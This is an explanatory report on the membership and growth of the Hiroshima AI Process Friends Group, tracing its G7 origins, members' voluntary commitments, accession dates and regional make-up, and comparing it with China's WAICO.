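# Membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and its growth

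## What the Friends Group is and what joining commits a government to

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments that support the principles for advanced artificial intelligence that the G7 agreed in 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Japan launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 with 49 members, and it had 66 by March 2026 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). A member is a country, or the European Union, listed in *Supporters* (2025), which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) publishes. The EU counts as one "region" alongside its 27 member states.

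A government that joins declares support for the "spirit" of the G7's work but takes on no new legal duty. Most of the detailed text behind the group is about companies and other AI developers.

### Where the group came from

*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) begins its history of the process with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Teramura and Iida are MIC officials, and Iida also chairs the Friends Group. The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023. Three weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told ministers to set up a forum on generative AI before the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The leaders suggested topics such as copyright,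 transparency and disinformation.

The first results came on 30 October 2023, when G7 leaders welcomed Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI (G7, 2023). They also told their ministers to consult governments outside the G7, "including developing and emerging economies". On 1 December the ministers completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7, 2023). It has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles (by then in a second version for all AI actors), the Code of Conduct, and joint projects. The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December.

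The Friends Group follows from a work plan that the ministers adopted at the same December meeting. The plan's first item was to "expand outreach to partner governments" to broaden support for the Guiding Principles and the Code. MIC's Japanese slides from that month, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* ("On the Hiroshima AI Process", 2023), describe this item more directly as outreach to increase the number of countries endorsing the two documents.

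According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the group at a side event on generative AI during the OECD's ministerial meeting in Paris. The launch took about twenty minutes. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, welcomed Japan's efforts. A Mexican under-secretary for trade and a Singaporean minister spoke for the participating countries and said they were willing to play an active part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined online. The ministry does not mention a signing ceremony or a joint declaration by the 49 members.

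Official and semi-official pages contain some errors in dates. MIC's slides, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* ("International developments on the Hiroshima AI Process and related matters", March 2025), put the launch of the Friends Group in May 2023, a year too early. The process itself began that month.

### What a member supports

The closest thing to a founding text is Kishida's speech at the launch, *Opening Remarks by KISHIDA Fumio, Prime Minister of Japan* (2024). He called the group "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process. He said that, together with the members, "we will work to implement" the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and would promote cooperation so that people all over the world could benefit from safe AI.

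This is a promise to try, and Japan's prime minister, Kishida, made it on the group's behalf. MIC's report a week later, *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), uses the firmer wording "implement international guidelines", but Kishida's speech is the better authority.

Japanese officials have not defined the "spirit" on the pages where they use the word, and they vary the verb that goes with it. MIC usually writes that members support the spirit and sometimes that they share it, while the foreign ministry's overview, *AI Diplomacy*, has them "endorse" it. Teramura and Iida are the most exact, writing that members "are expected to support the spirit of" the Guiding Principles and the Code, which ties the commitment to two identifiable documents. The commitment is still loose, since a government could presumably support the spirit of the Code and have doubts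 about specific measures such as watermarking.

According to Teramura and Iida, members meet online or in person to share information about AI, and they hold workshops or conferences with industry and academics. Members also adopted an Action Plan in March 2026, which they carry out "on a voluntary basis".

### Whom the documents address

Of the documents that members support, only the work plan is meant mainly for governments, and the G7 wrote that plan for itself.

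| Document | Date | For whom | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guiding Principles for developers | 30 October 2023 | Organisations that develop or use the most advanced AI systems | Eleven principles |
| Code of Conduct | 30 October 2023 | Organisations that develop advanced AI systems | Eleven actions, one for each principle, in more detail |
| Guiding Principles for all AI actors | 1 December 2023 | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI | The same eleven principles, plus a twelfth |
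| Work plan | 1 December 2023 | The G7 governments | Outreach to other governments, encouragement of developers, monitoring tools, joint projects |

Under the twelfth principle in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, actors should use AI responsibly by improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The other eleven principles apply to actors only "when and as relevant and appropriate", since some make sense only for developers.

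The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is addressed to organisations in the public sector as well as in business, academia and civil society. A state laboratory that trains a large model would therefore be among those addressed, but as a developer, whether or not its government had joined the Friends Group.

The eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are, in brief:

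1. Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and what they should and should not do.
4. Share information and report incidents, working with industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
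6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance by watermarking, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
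11. Manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of the actions are quite specific. Under the first, the G7 wants developers to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to offensive cyber capabilities, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the sixth, it wants them to keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in a secure environment with limited access.

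Organisations are supposed to carry out every action in the Code. Governments are listed among the parties with which developers should share information. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents, accordingly classes the Code as one that "primarily applies to the private sector, rather than the government". Even developers are free to ignore the Code, since the G7 offers it as "voluntary guidance".

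Under the Code's preamble, states "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", but those obligations already bind states whether or not they join the Friends Group. The G7 also allows jurisdictions to implement the actions in their own ways, and asks developers to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. So the G7 expected governments to go further, but it set no date and did not describe what the rules should contain.

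### What joining leaves out

The Friends Group has no founding treaty, so parliaments have nothing to ratify. Neither the G7's documents nor Kishida's speech sets a deadline for members, sets a minimum standard for national law, or creates a body to review members' actions. The G7 did promise to develop monitoring tools, but these were to monitor organisations that apply the Code.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that trains AI policy specialists and advises governments, regards this as a weakness. Its page *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) quotes its June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, in which it called the process "critical progress" but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Habuka and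 Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, are more positive and see in the G7's framework "a promising signal of international alignment". They were writing about the G7's own agreement, but joining the Friends Group can also fairly be described as a signal, though one that in CAIDP's view gives nobody an enforceable right.

### The Partners' Community and the Reporting Framework

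Companies, international organisations and non-profits support the Friends Group through a separate body, the Partners' Community, rather than as members. MIC announced the Partners' Community at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* explains that partners help member governments to understand and apply the process and encourage more developers to report on their practices. The two bodies are easy to confuse. CAIDP, for example, belongs to the Partners' Community but has described itself as one of the first civil society members of the Friends Group.

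In its March 2025 slides, MIC says that participation creates no obligations, financial or otherwise, but this applies only to partners. For governments, MIC uses the word "voluntary", and its descriptions of the group include no equivalent statement.

The Reporting Framework, the monitoring tool the G7 had promised, is a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code of Conduct. The OECD has run it since February 2025 and publishes the answers. The questions fall under seven headings, from risk identification to research. Taking part is voluntary, and a government's membership of the Friends Group does not oblige its companies to answer. The OECD released a second version in May 2026. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that an organisation can complete this version without naming any AI risk it faces.

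### How a government joins

MIC keeps the list of members and announces new ones, usually in a single line. The first such entry in MIC's *News & Updates* (2025) is typical. On 14 May 2024, twelve days after the launch, the ministry wrote that Kenya had joined and linked to the current list. The entry did not mention an application, a vote or any conditions.

MIC's membership page and accession notices give no membership criteria, application procedure, fee or exit rule, and a search in Japanese found no joining procedure. Japan may settle these matters through its embassies without publishing them. The only publicly visible step is the addition of a country's name to the list.

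Governments have described joining in different ways. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that Australia "became a member" at the Paris event. It called the framework "a voluntary set of principles" consistent with Australia's existing policy and with other global principles the country already supported. The department announced no new law or programme with membership. The benefit it mentioned was that the group would help bring diverse Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

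The United Arab Emirates presented its membership more as an award. Its minister for AI, Omar Sultan AlOlama, wrote on X that the country "has been selected" as a member, in a post that Arab News Japan reproduced. The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* uses the same verb. If Japan did select members, it has not said on what basis. It is more likely that Japan invited governments and the willing ones accepted, since 49 were ready on the first day and the G7 wanted more supporters. AlOlama also wrote that the UAE was the only Arab member, which was true until Egypt joined in 2025.

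A country can attend a meeting without being a member. Brazil attended the Tokyo meeting of March 2026 as an observer, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Membership does not seem to require attendance, since only 34 of the 66 members took part. It is less clear how a government would leave, because no founder had left by October 2025, when MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) still listed all 49.

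## Who joined and when, and how to check the count

The Friends Group grew from 49 members at its launch to 55 by the end of 2024, 58 by October 2025 and 66 by March 2026. Japanese officials have published lists that name the first 58. Attendance at the March 2026 meeting suggests that Peru and Switzerland are among the last eight, but the other six remain unidentified.

### The founding members

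Kishida gave the number of members as 49 in his speech but didn't name them, as Newsday noted in its report on the launch. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them "as of May 2, 2024" at the end of its page about the launch event, *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024). The ministry put the EU with the G7 countries and listed everyone else alphabetically. The table has the same names but puts EU members outside the G7 in two separate rows, according to when they joined the EU.

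| Group | Founding members | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | 8 |
| Other EU member states, in the EU before 2004 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden | 11 |
| Other EU member states, in the EU since 2004 or later | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 13 |
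| Other countries | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, India, Laos, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Serbia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 17 |

The founders were therefore 48 countries and the EU. They have no separate accession dates, since the group began with all of them.

Someone who has only a later list can identify the founders by removing the countries that joined after the launch. The full list that MIC published on 29 October 2025 has 58 entries, made up of 57 countries and the EU. Nine of those countries joined after the launch: Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam, Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt. Removing them leaves the same 49 names that the foreign ministry listed in May 2024. This works because no founder had left between the two lists.

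A list from the group's second month leads to the same result. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) lists 53 members as of 30 June 2024: the 49 founders plus Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria and Israel. It therefore also supports the first four accessions in the table below.

### Accessions since the launch

The dates for 2024 come from the notices on MIC's news page. MIC posted none for later members, so their dates are ranges.

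| Date | New members | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 May 2024 | The 49 founders | 49 |
| 14 May 2024 | Kenya | 50 |
| 30 May 2024 | Brunei, Nigeria | 52 |
| 9 June 2024 | Israel | 53 |
| 6 September 2024 | Cambodia | 54 |
| 2 December 2024 | Viet Nam | 55 |
| Between 28 February and 29 October 2025 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt | 58 |
| Between 29 October 2025 and 16 March 2026 | Peru and Switzerland (inferred), six others not identified | 66 |

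In its October 2025 press release, MIC wrote that the year's three new members, Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt, had joined since the group's first in-person meeting on 27 and 28 February, but it did not give their joining dates. If these three brought the group to 58, it had 55 members at the time of the meeting. Adding up the 2024 notices also gives 55, so MIC does not seem to have missed anyone out.

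Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the country as a member in an article published on 21 July 2025, Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved in...* (2025). Malaysia must have joined between the end of February and that day.

Egypt may have been the last of the three to join, but the evidence is weak. It comes from slides for a November 2025 talk, Iida (2025), *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* ("The state of governance discussions in the digital field, including AI"). A timeline in the slides puts the group's size in 2025 at 56, which would have been right when only one of the three had joined. A later slide gives 58 as of October, but its text lists only 57 names, including Malaysia and Indonesia but not Egypt. Iida may have reused an older slide and updated the total without adding the newest name, but he could equally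 have left Egypt out by mistake.

Five of the nine countries that joined between the launch and October 2025 are in Southeast Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, Viet Nam, Malaysia and Indonesia. Japan had been recruiting there. MIC's plan for cooperation with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, includes encouraging ASEAN members to join both the Friends Group and the Global Partnership on AI.

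### The eight members added by March 2026

The total of 66 comes from MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026). MIC did not name the new members but listed the nine countries that sent ministers: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. All except Peru and Switzerland were on the October 2025 list.

Peru and Switzerland very probably attended as members, not guests. MIC counted 34 participants from the Friends Group and one observer country, Brazil, for a total of 35, so Brazil was the only non-member in the count. Unless MIC put them in the wrong category, Peru and Switzerland must have joined after 29 October 2025 and by the time of the meeting on 15 and 16 March. A notice from either government would be better evidence and might also give a joining date.

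There are only weak leads for the other six. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists several AI programmes with countries that were not members in October 2025. Japan announced support for AI training and governance in Africa in August 2025 and launched an AI partnership with Central Asian states on 20 December. It also invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam to Japan from 14 to 20 March 2026. Their visit overlapped with the Friends Group's meeting.

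An invitation to the programme does not establish membership, so the Philippines cannot be counted as a member on that basis. Of the other six invitees, five were already members, but Brazil was not.

The Action Plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group adopted at the meeting does not help identify the six either. The only governments with ministries or agencies leading projects in it are those of Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, and all four were members by October 2025. The Partners' Community is not a reliable guide to membership either. One partner is Impact AI, which Iida describes as a South African company, but South Africa was not on the October list. South Africa could be one of the six, but a company's partnership is not evidence that its government has joined.

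Eight is also the net increase, so if one member had left between October and March, nine countries would have had to join to reach 66. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only a full list of names could rule it out.

The March total is the latest available. CAIDP still cited it in June 2026, dated 16 March. MIC took up to eight months to announce the 2025 accessions, so governments may have joined or left since March unnoticed.

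### How counts go wrong

Most counting mistakes involve the EU, because the published totals already include it. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan states that the number of "countries and regions amounts to 66", which means 65 countries and the EU.

The membership total already includes the EU, but some sources add it again. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026), reporting on the March meeting, gave the membership as 66 "and the European Union", or 67 in all. Iida, the group's chair, wrote in his June 2024 slides that Japan would work with "the 49 countries and a region", which would be 50, although elsewhere in the same slides he used the correct "49 countries/region". CAIDP sometimes writes "66 countries", which has the right total but counts the EU as a country.

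Readers can also miscount EU states from the lists. Iida's June 2024 list has only 24 names under its heading for EU member countries because he had already put France, Germany and Italy under the G7.

The foreign ministry's list for the day of the launch has exactly 49 entries, but press reports were less precise. Newsday wrote "some 49" and Arab News Japan "approximately 49". Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* wrongly gives "more than 49". Arab News Japan also dated the group's establishment to 2023, the year the G7 began the wider process.

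The 2024 dates in the table are those on MIC's website notices, and a government may have agreed to join days or weeks earlier. MIC also may not have posted every notice on its stated date, since Israel's is dated 9 June 2024, a Sunday. For most purposes, it is safest to write that a country had joined "by" the date given.

Cambodia is the only member for which two official sources give conflicting joining dates. Its Ministry of Post and Telecommunications says it joined in May 2024, while MIC's notice gives 6 September. MIC's date is more credible as the start of formal membership, because Cambodia was not among the 53 members that Iida listed at the end of June. The Cambodian ministry may have confused the country's accession with the group's launch, or counted from an earlier decision to join.

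Old lists are probably the biggest source of error when checking whether a country is a member. In June 2026 the English version of MIC's membership page was still marked "as of May 2025". A list from that month cannot include any of the eight members that joined after October 2025, and it may lack some of the three that joined earlier that year, so a country missing from it may still be a member. MIC's news page was also behind in April 2026, when its latest accession notice was still Viet Nam's. The best first source for current names is the Japanese version of the membership page, which is linked from MIC's report on the March meeting. If a country is not listed there, the next best source is its own foreign or digital ministry.

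### The pace of growth

About three-quarters of the 66 members were there on the first day. The 17 additions since then have come at an uneven pace:

| Period | Length | Additions | Additions per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 May to 2 December 2024 | 7 months | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 December 2024 to 29 October 2025 | 11 months | 3 | 0.3 |
| 29 October 2025 to 16 March 2026 | 4.5 months | 8 | 1.8 |

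On these figures, the group grew about six times as fast in the most recent period as in the one before. But these rates are averages, and growth in 2024 was uneven. Four of that year's six additions came within six weeks of the launch, and some of those governments may have just needed a little longer to decide. Only Cambodia and Viet Nam joined in the rest of the year. For the most recent period, MIC has published only the totals at the start and the end, so the eight new members could have joined steadily over the winter or all in the same week.

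MIC has not explained the acceleration. The March 2026 meeting is one possible reason, because it gave Japan an occasion to approach governments and gave them an event to attend. MIC also said that one aim of the meeting was to expand the group, including in the Global South. But the February 2025 meeting had no such effect, since only Viet Nam joined in the three months before it.

Japan's wider diplomacy on AI may have mattered more. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan launched an AI initiative with ASEAN on 26 October 2025, three days before MIC published its list of 58, and the partnership with Central Asia followed in December. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the only two new members that can be identified, Peru and Switzerland, are outside those regions.

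## Which regions are represented and which AI powers are absent

More than half of the countries on the last full list of Friends Group members are European. China, Russia and Brazil are not on it. In July 2026, all three were among the 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a separate body based in Shanghai. At least seven Friends Group countries have also signed WAICO's founding agreement, six of them in Southeast Asia.

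### Members by region

The October 2025 figures below come from the list MIC published on 29 October. They exclude the EU's own entry because its 27 member states are already counted.

| Region | Countries at launch, May 2024 | Countries in October 2025 | Share in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 31 | 31 | 54% |
| East, South and Southeast Asia | 6 | 11 | 19% |
| Americas | 7 | 7 | 12% |
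| Middle East | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| Africa | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Oceania | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| Total | 48 | 57 | |

Europe here means the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Norway, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Türkiye is grouped with the Middle East and Egypt with Africa. Other classifications would change little. For example, the UN's statisticians put Cyprus in Western Asia, which would leave Europe with 30 countries, still a majority.

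All nine countries that joined between the launch and October 2025 are outside Europe: five in Southeast Asia, three in Africa, and Israel. Europe's share of the membership therefore fell from 65% to 54%, although no European country left.

Southeast Asia is well covered. Eight of ASEAN's eleven members were on the October list, up from three at the launch, and only Myanmar, the Philippines and Timor-Leste were missing. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only members among Africa's 54 countries. India was the only member in South Asia, and Central Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands had none.

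No newer full list is available. The group had gained eight members by March 2026, and besides Peru and Switzerland, there are clues to the identities of two more.

The Philippines probably joined too. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026) reports that officials from seven countries, including the Philippines, took part in the meeting, and describes only Brazil as an observer. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) also lists Brazil as the only observer country, so if MIC counted the Philippine officials as a national delegation, it must have counted them among the members. But they could have come just as guests of the foreign ministry, so this is weaker evidence than a minister's attendance.

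The other is Kazakhstan. The Government of Kazakhstan's undated page *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process* describes a meeting where its ambassador and Japan's minister discussed the country's "participation in the activities" of the Friends Group. This suggests membership, but the page does not use the word "member" or give a joining date. The meeting took place after December 2025, so Kazakhstan may have joined after the March count.

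The group had 65 countries in March 2026, of which 32, or just under half, may have been European. This count assumes that Switzerland was the only new European member.

### Rich countries and the Global South

Most of the Friends Group's founding members were OECD countries. They included 36 of the OECD's 38 members, all but Israel and Switzerland. Israel joined a month later. If Switzerland has also joined, every OECD country is now a member.

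OECD countries' share of the group has fallen because most new members are from outside the OECD. They made up 75% of the countries at launch, 65% in October 2025 and at most about 58% in March 2026, when no more than 38 of the 65 countries could have been OECD members.

Japan wanted this wider membership. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the process as expanding beyond the G7 to "countries and regions across the Global South", a loose term for developing and emerging economies. According to March 2025 slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), the first in-person meeting was meant to strengthen cooperation with many countries beyond the G7, including developing ones, and to give the developing countries some training.

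The Global South has no official list, but a crude measure is the number of members outside both Europe and the OECD. This number rose from 6 at launch (Argentina, India, Laos, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates) to 14 in October 2025. By this measure, Japan has made real progress, although the count includes rich countries such as Singapore and leaves out Mexico and Colombia, which are OECD members.

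Japan also has commercial reasons for this outreach. The foreign ministry lists "the global expansion of Japan's AI business" among the aims of its AI diplomacy. Seven of the thirteen stops on the visiting officials' programme in March 2026 were company visits or pitching sessions with start-ups.

How far Japan's regional programmes explain who joined varies by region:

- **Southeast Asia.** The link is strongest here, since MIC had an explicit plan to encourage ASEAN members to join. Cooperation has continued since. MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* ("Promotion of international ICT strategy", 2026), a chapter of its annual white paper, reports that Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers adopted a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in 2026.
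- **Central Asia.** An outline of Japan's December 2025 partnership with the region, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes stronger cooperation "through the Hiroshima AI Process" under the heading of institutions and governance. In late February 2026, the foreign ministry brought AI officials from all five Central Asian states to Japan, less than three weeks before the Friends Group met. Kazakhstan's participation fits this sequence, but there is no sign yet that the other four have joined.
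- **Africa.** Kenya and Nigeria joined in May 2024, more than a year before Japan announced its programme for AI training and governance in Africa. The programme cannot explain their accession, though it may have helped with later members.

Joining gives these countries access to meetings and training, but they had no vote on the documents they support. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer warn that developing countries risk "being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". They see the Hiroshima AI Process as part of the remedy because it is flexible and countries can use it before they have formal regulation. But the G7 wrote the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct before the Friends Group existed, so the warning also applies to the process. Callegari and Alaamer work at the World Economic Forum, which belongs to the Partners' Community.

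### The five missing G20 countries

Of the G20's 19 member countries, 14 were on the Friends Group's October 2025 list. The five absent countries were China, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The EU belongs to both groups, while the African Union belongs only to the G20.

| Country | Position in the Friends Group | Position in WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Not on the October 2025 list, no sign of joining since | Founder and host |
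| Russia | Not on the October 2025 list, no sign of joining since | Founder |
| Brazil | Observer in March 2026, no sign of joining since | Founder |
| Saudi Arabia | Not on the October 2025 list, later status unconfirmed | Not among the signatories identified so far |
| South Africa | Not on the October 2025 list, later status unconfirmed | Not among the signatories identified so far |

At least four of the eight members that joined the following winter remain unidentified, so Saudi Arabia or South Africa could be among them. China and Russia are much less likely to have joined unnoticed.

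G20 membership reflects economic weight, which is only a rough guide to a country's importance in AI. Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are outside the G20 but belong to the Friends Group. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is in neither. In AI itself, China's absence matters by far the most. Callegari and Alaamer compare how the EU, the UK, the US and China approach AI governance, and of these only China is unrepresented in the group.

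None of the five governments appears to have explained publicly why it has not joined, and Japan has not said which governments it invited. Any explanation for their absence is therefore an inference.

The five absent countries probably didn't stay out because they oppose international AI principles in general. According to MIC's white paper, G20 ministers agreed on the G20's first AI principles in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, and the leaders did the same in Osaka. All five countries were in the G20 at the time. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China co-sponsored a UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with the G7 countries in March 2024. Brazil and China co-sponsored another that July, on helping countries build AI capacity.

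A more likely obstacle for China is that the G7 wrote the texts. China had a say in the G20 principles and the UN resolutions, but a country that joins the Friends Group can only support what the G7 has already agreed. Japan may also not have wanted China to join, since its foreign ministry describes its partners in AI governance as "like-minded countries and those from the Global South". An invitation to Russia seems even less likely, given its relations with the G7 since it invaded Ukraine.

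Brazil is closer to the group. It accepted a place in the foreign ministry's visit programme and sat in on the Tokyo meeting, so neither side objects to contact. Brazil may be considering membership, or it may prefer to follow the discussions without endorsing a G7 text. It helped found WAICO four months after the meeting, but several Friends Group members did too, so this does not show which explanation is right.

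There is less evidence about South Africa and Saudi Arabia. South Africa is interested in AI diplomacy, since it hosted a meeting of G20 ministers on AI in September 2025.

### The United States and India

The United States joined as a founder under President Biden and was still on MIC's list in October 2025, nine months into President Trump's second term. The Trump administration does not seem to have made any public statement about the Friends Group.

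The best evidence of the United States' attitude is indirect and comes from two G7 texts that CAIDP quotes. In June 2025, G7 leaders agreed on a plan for AI adoption in which they said they intended to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust". In December, G7 ministers recognised the role of the Reporting Framework and "the interest in its continued uptake". As a G7 member, the United States was at least willing to accept this wording. But neither passage is about the Friends Group, and a government can accept a sentence in a joint text without being enthusiastic about it.

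The United States seems to keep some distance from the group. It was not among the nine countries that sent ministers to Tokyo in March 2026, although a lower-ranking American official may have attended. American companies have taken on many of the group's projects, but no US government agency leads one.

The United States has also been building its own AI partnerships. Kazakhstan joined two of them in June 2026 at a State Department-supported ceremony in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). One, Pax Silica, covers AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. The other, the AI Opportunity Partnership, focuses on "pro-innovation regulation", start-ups, and research and development, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. The Code of Conduct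 focuses much more on finding and reducing risks. The US administration probably cares more about its own partnerships than about the Friends Group, but it has not left the group or, as far as is known, asked others to leave.

India is also a founder and the only one of the original five BRICS countries in the group. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa are not members. India has close bilateral ties with Japan on AI. The two countries launched a cooperation initiative in August 2025 and held their first strategic dialogue under it in Mumbai and Bengaluru in April 2026. India did not send a minister to the Tokyo meeting, but it also stayed out of WAICO's founding (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*).

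### WAICO, the China-led alternative

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Li warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The proposal included training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. A year passed before any country formally joined. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China was still preparing the organisation and said that all parties were welcome.

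On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization". It is therefore more formal than the Friends Group, which has no treaty. Their stated aims differ less. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as international cooperation and governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The agreement also commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

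A complete list of the 29 countries is hard to find. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. Together, AsiaOne, Xinhua and Starr identify 15 founders: those six, China, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Pakistan.

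Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. WAICO therefore had at least 37 signatories by 31 July, of which 23 can be identified.

Seven of the 23 were on the Friends Group's October 2025 list, and Kazakhstan is a probable eighth:

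| Country | Friends Group | Signed WAICO agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laos | Founder | 16 July 2026 |
| Serbia | Founder | 16 July 2026 |
| Cambodia | Joined later | 16 July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Joined later | 16 July 2026 |
| Malaysia | Joined later | 16 July 2026 |
| Brunei | Joined later | 31 July 2026 |
| Viet Nam | Joined later | 31 July 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Participates, probably as a member | 16 July 2026 |

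The true overlap may be larger. Nine of the ten African founders of WAICO are unidentified, and they could include Egypt, Kenya or Nigeria. About five Asian founders are also unidentified, and the United Arab Emirates could be one of them. Singapore and Thailand were not founders, since Starr names all five founders from ASEAN and neither is among them.

WAICO is also easy to confuse with another Chinese initiative, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which is itself easy to confuse with the Friends Group. A government that calls itself a "friend" in AI diplomacy could mean either group. China and Zambia co-chair the capacity-building group, which meets at the United Nations. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026) shortens its name to "Friends of AI Group". Over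 120 representatives from more than 50 countries and international organisations attended the group's meeting in New York in May 2026, but this attendance figure cannot be compared with the Friends Group's 66 members.

### Are these two rival blocs?

Outlook Business presents WAICO as China's bid to challenge American influence over AI rules. Membership gives some support to the idea of two blocs, since no G7 country or EU member is among WAICO's known signatories and neither China nor Russia is in the Friends Group.

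But the idea fits Southeast Asia poorly. All five countries from the region that joined the Friends Group after its launch had signed the WAICO agreement by 31 July 2026. They were also active in the Friends Group. The ministers who gave the keynote speeches at its March 2026 meeting came from Malaysia and Cambodia. Four of the eight countries other than Japan that sent ministers to the meeting (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia) became founders of WAICO four months later.

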